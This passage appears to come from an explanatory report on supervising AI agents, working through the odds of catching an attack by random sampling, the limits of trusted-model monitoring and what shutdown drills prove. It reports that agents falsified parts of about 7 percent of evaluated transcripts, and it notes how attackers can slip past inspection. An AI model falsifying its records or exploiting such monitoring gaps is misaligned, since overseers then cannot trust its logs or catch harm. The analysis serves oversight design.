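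She can also check a random sample. METR estimates that by the afternoon of 11 July, about 60 percent of the messages and files on the board related to the attack. If a supervisor had opened ten items at random and recognised the attack-related ones half the time, each item would have had a 30 percent chance of alerting her. The chance of missing the attack in all ten would have been 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent. With five items, it would have been about 17 percent. Training that improved her recognition from 50 to 80 percent would reduce that to about 4 percent.

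Checking a sample of actions works only when misconduct is common and the supervisor knows where to look. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 100 will contain no harmful actions about nine times in ten, however skilled she is. The sample also has to come from records that the agents can't change. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says these attempts did not affect the logs that its monitoring systems read.

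People working alone also cannot meet very high standards. Some proposed safety methods use a trusted AI model to choose suspicious outputs for people to inspect, and assume that inspection always reveals an attack. In Gan and Gan's example, reviewers without the checker would need 6.3 times the expertise of those who catch half of attacks to catch 99 percent. An attacker can also try many times, or choose a kind of error that nobody has practised finding.

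Drills are still worth running despite this objection, but a company should limit what it claims afterward. If the responders paused the test after 20 minutes and stopped all 12 copies, the company has some evidence that they can stop agents once an alert arrives, but it has learned nothing about harmful actions that trigger no alert. To guard against those, it has to limit which systems the agents can reach and how much they can change before somebody checks.
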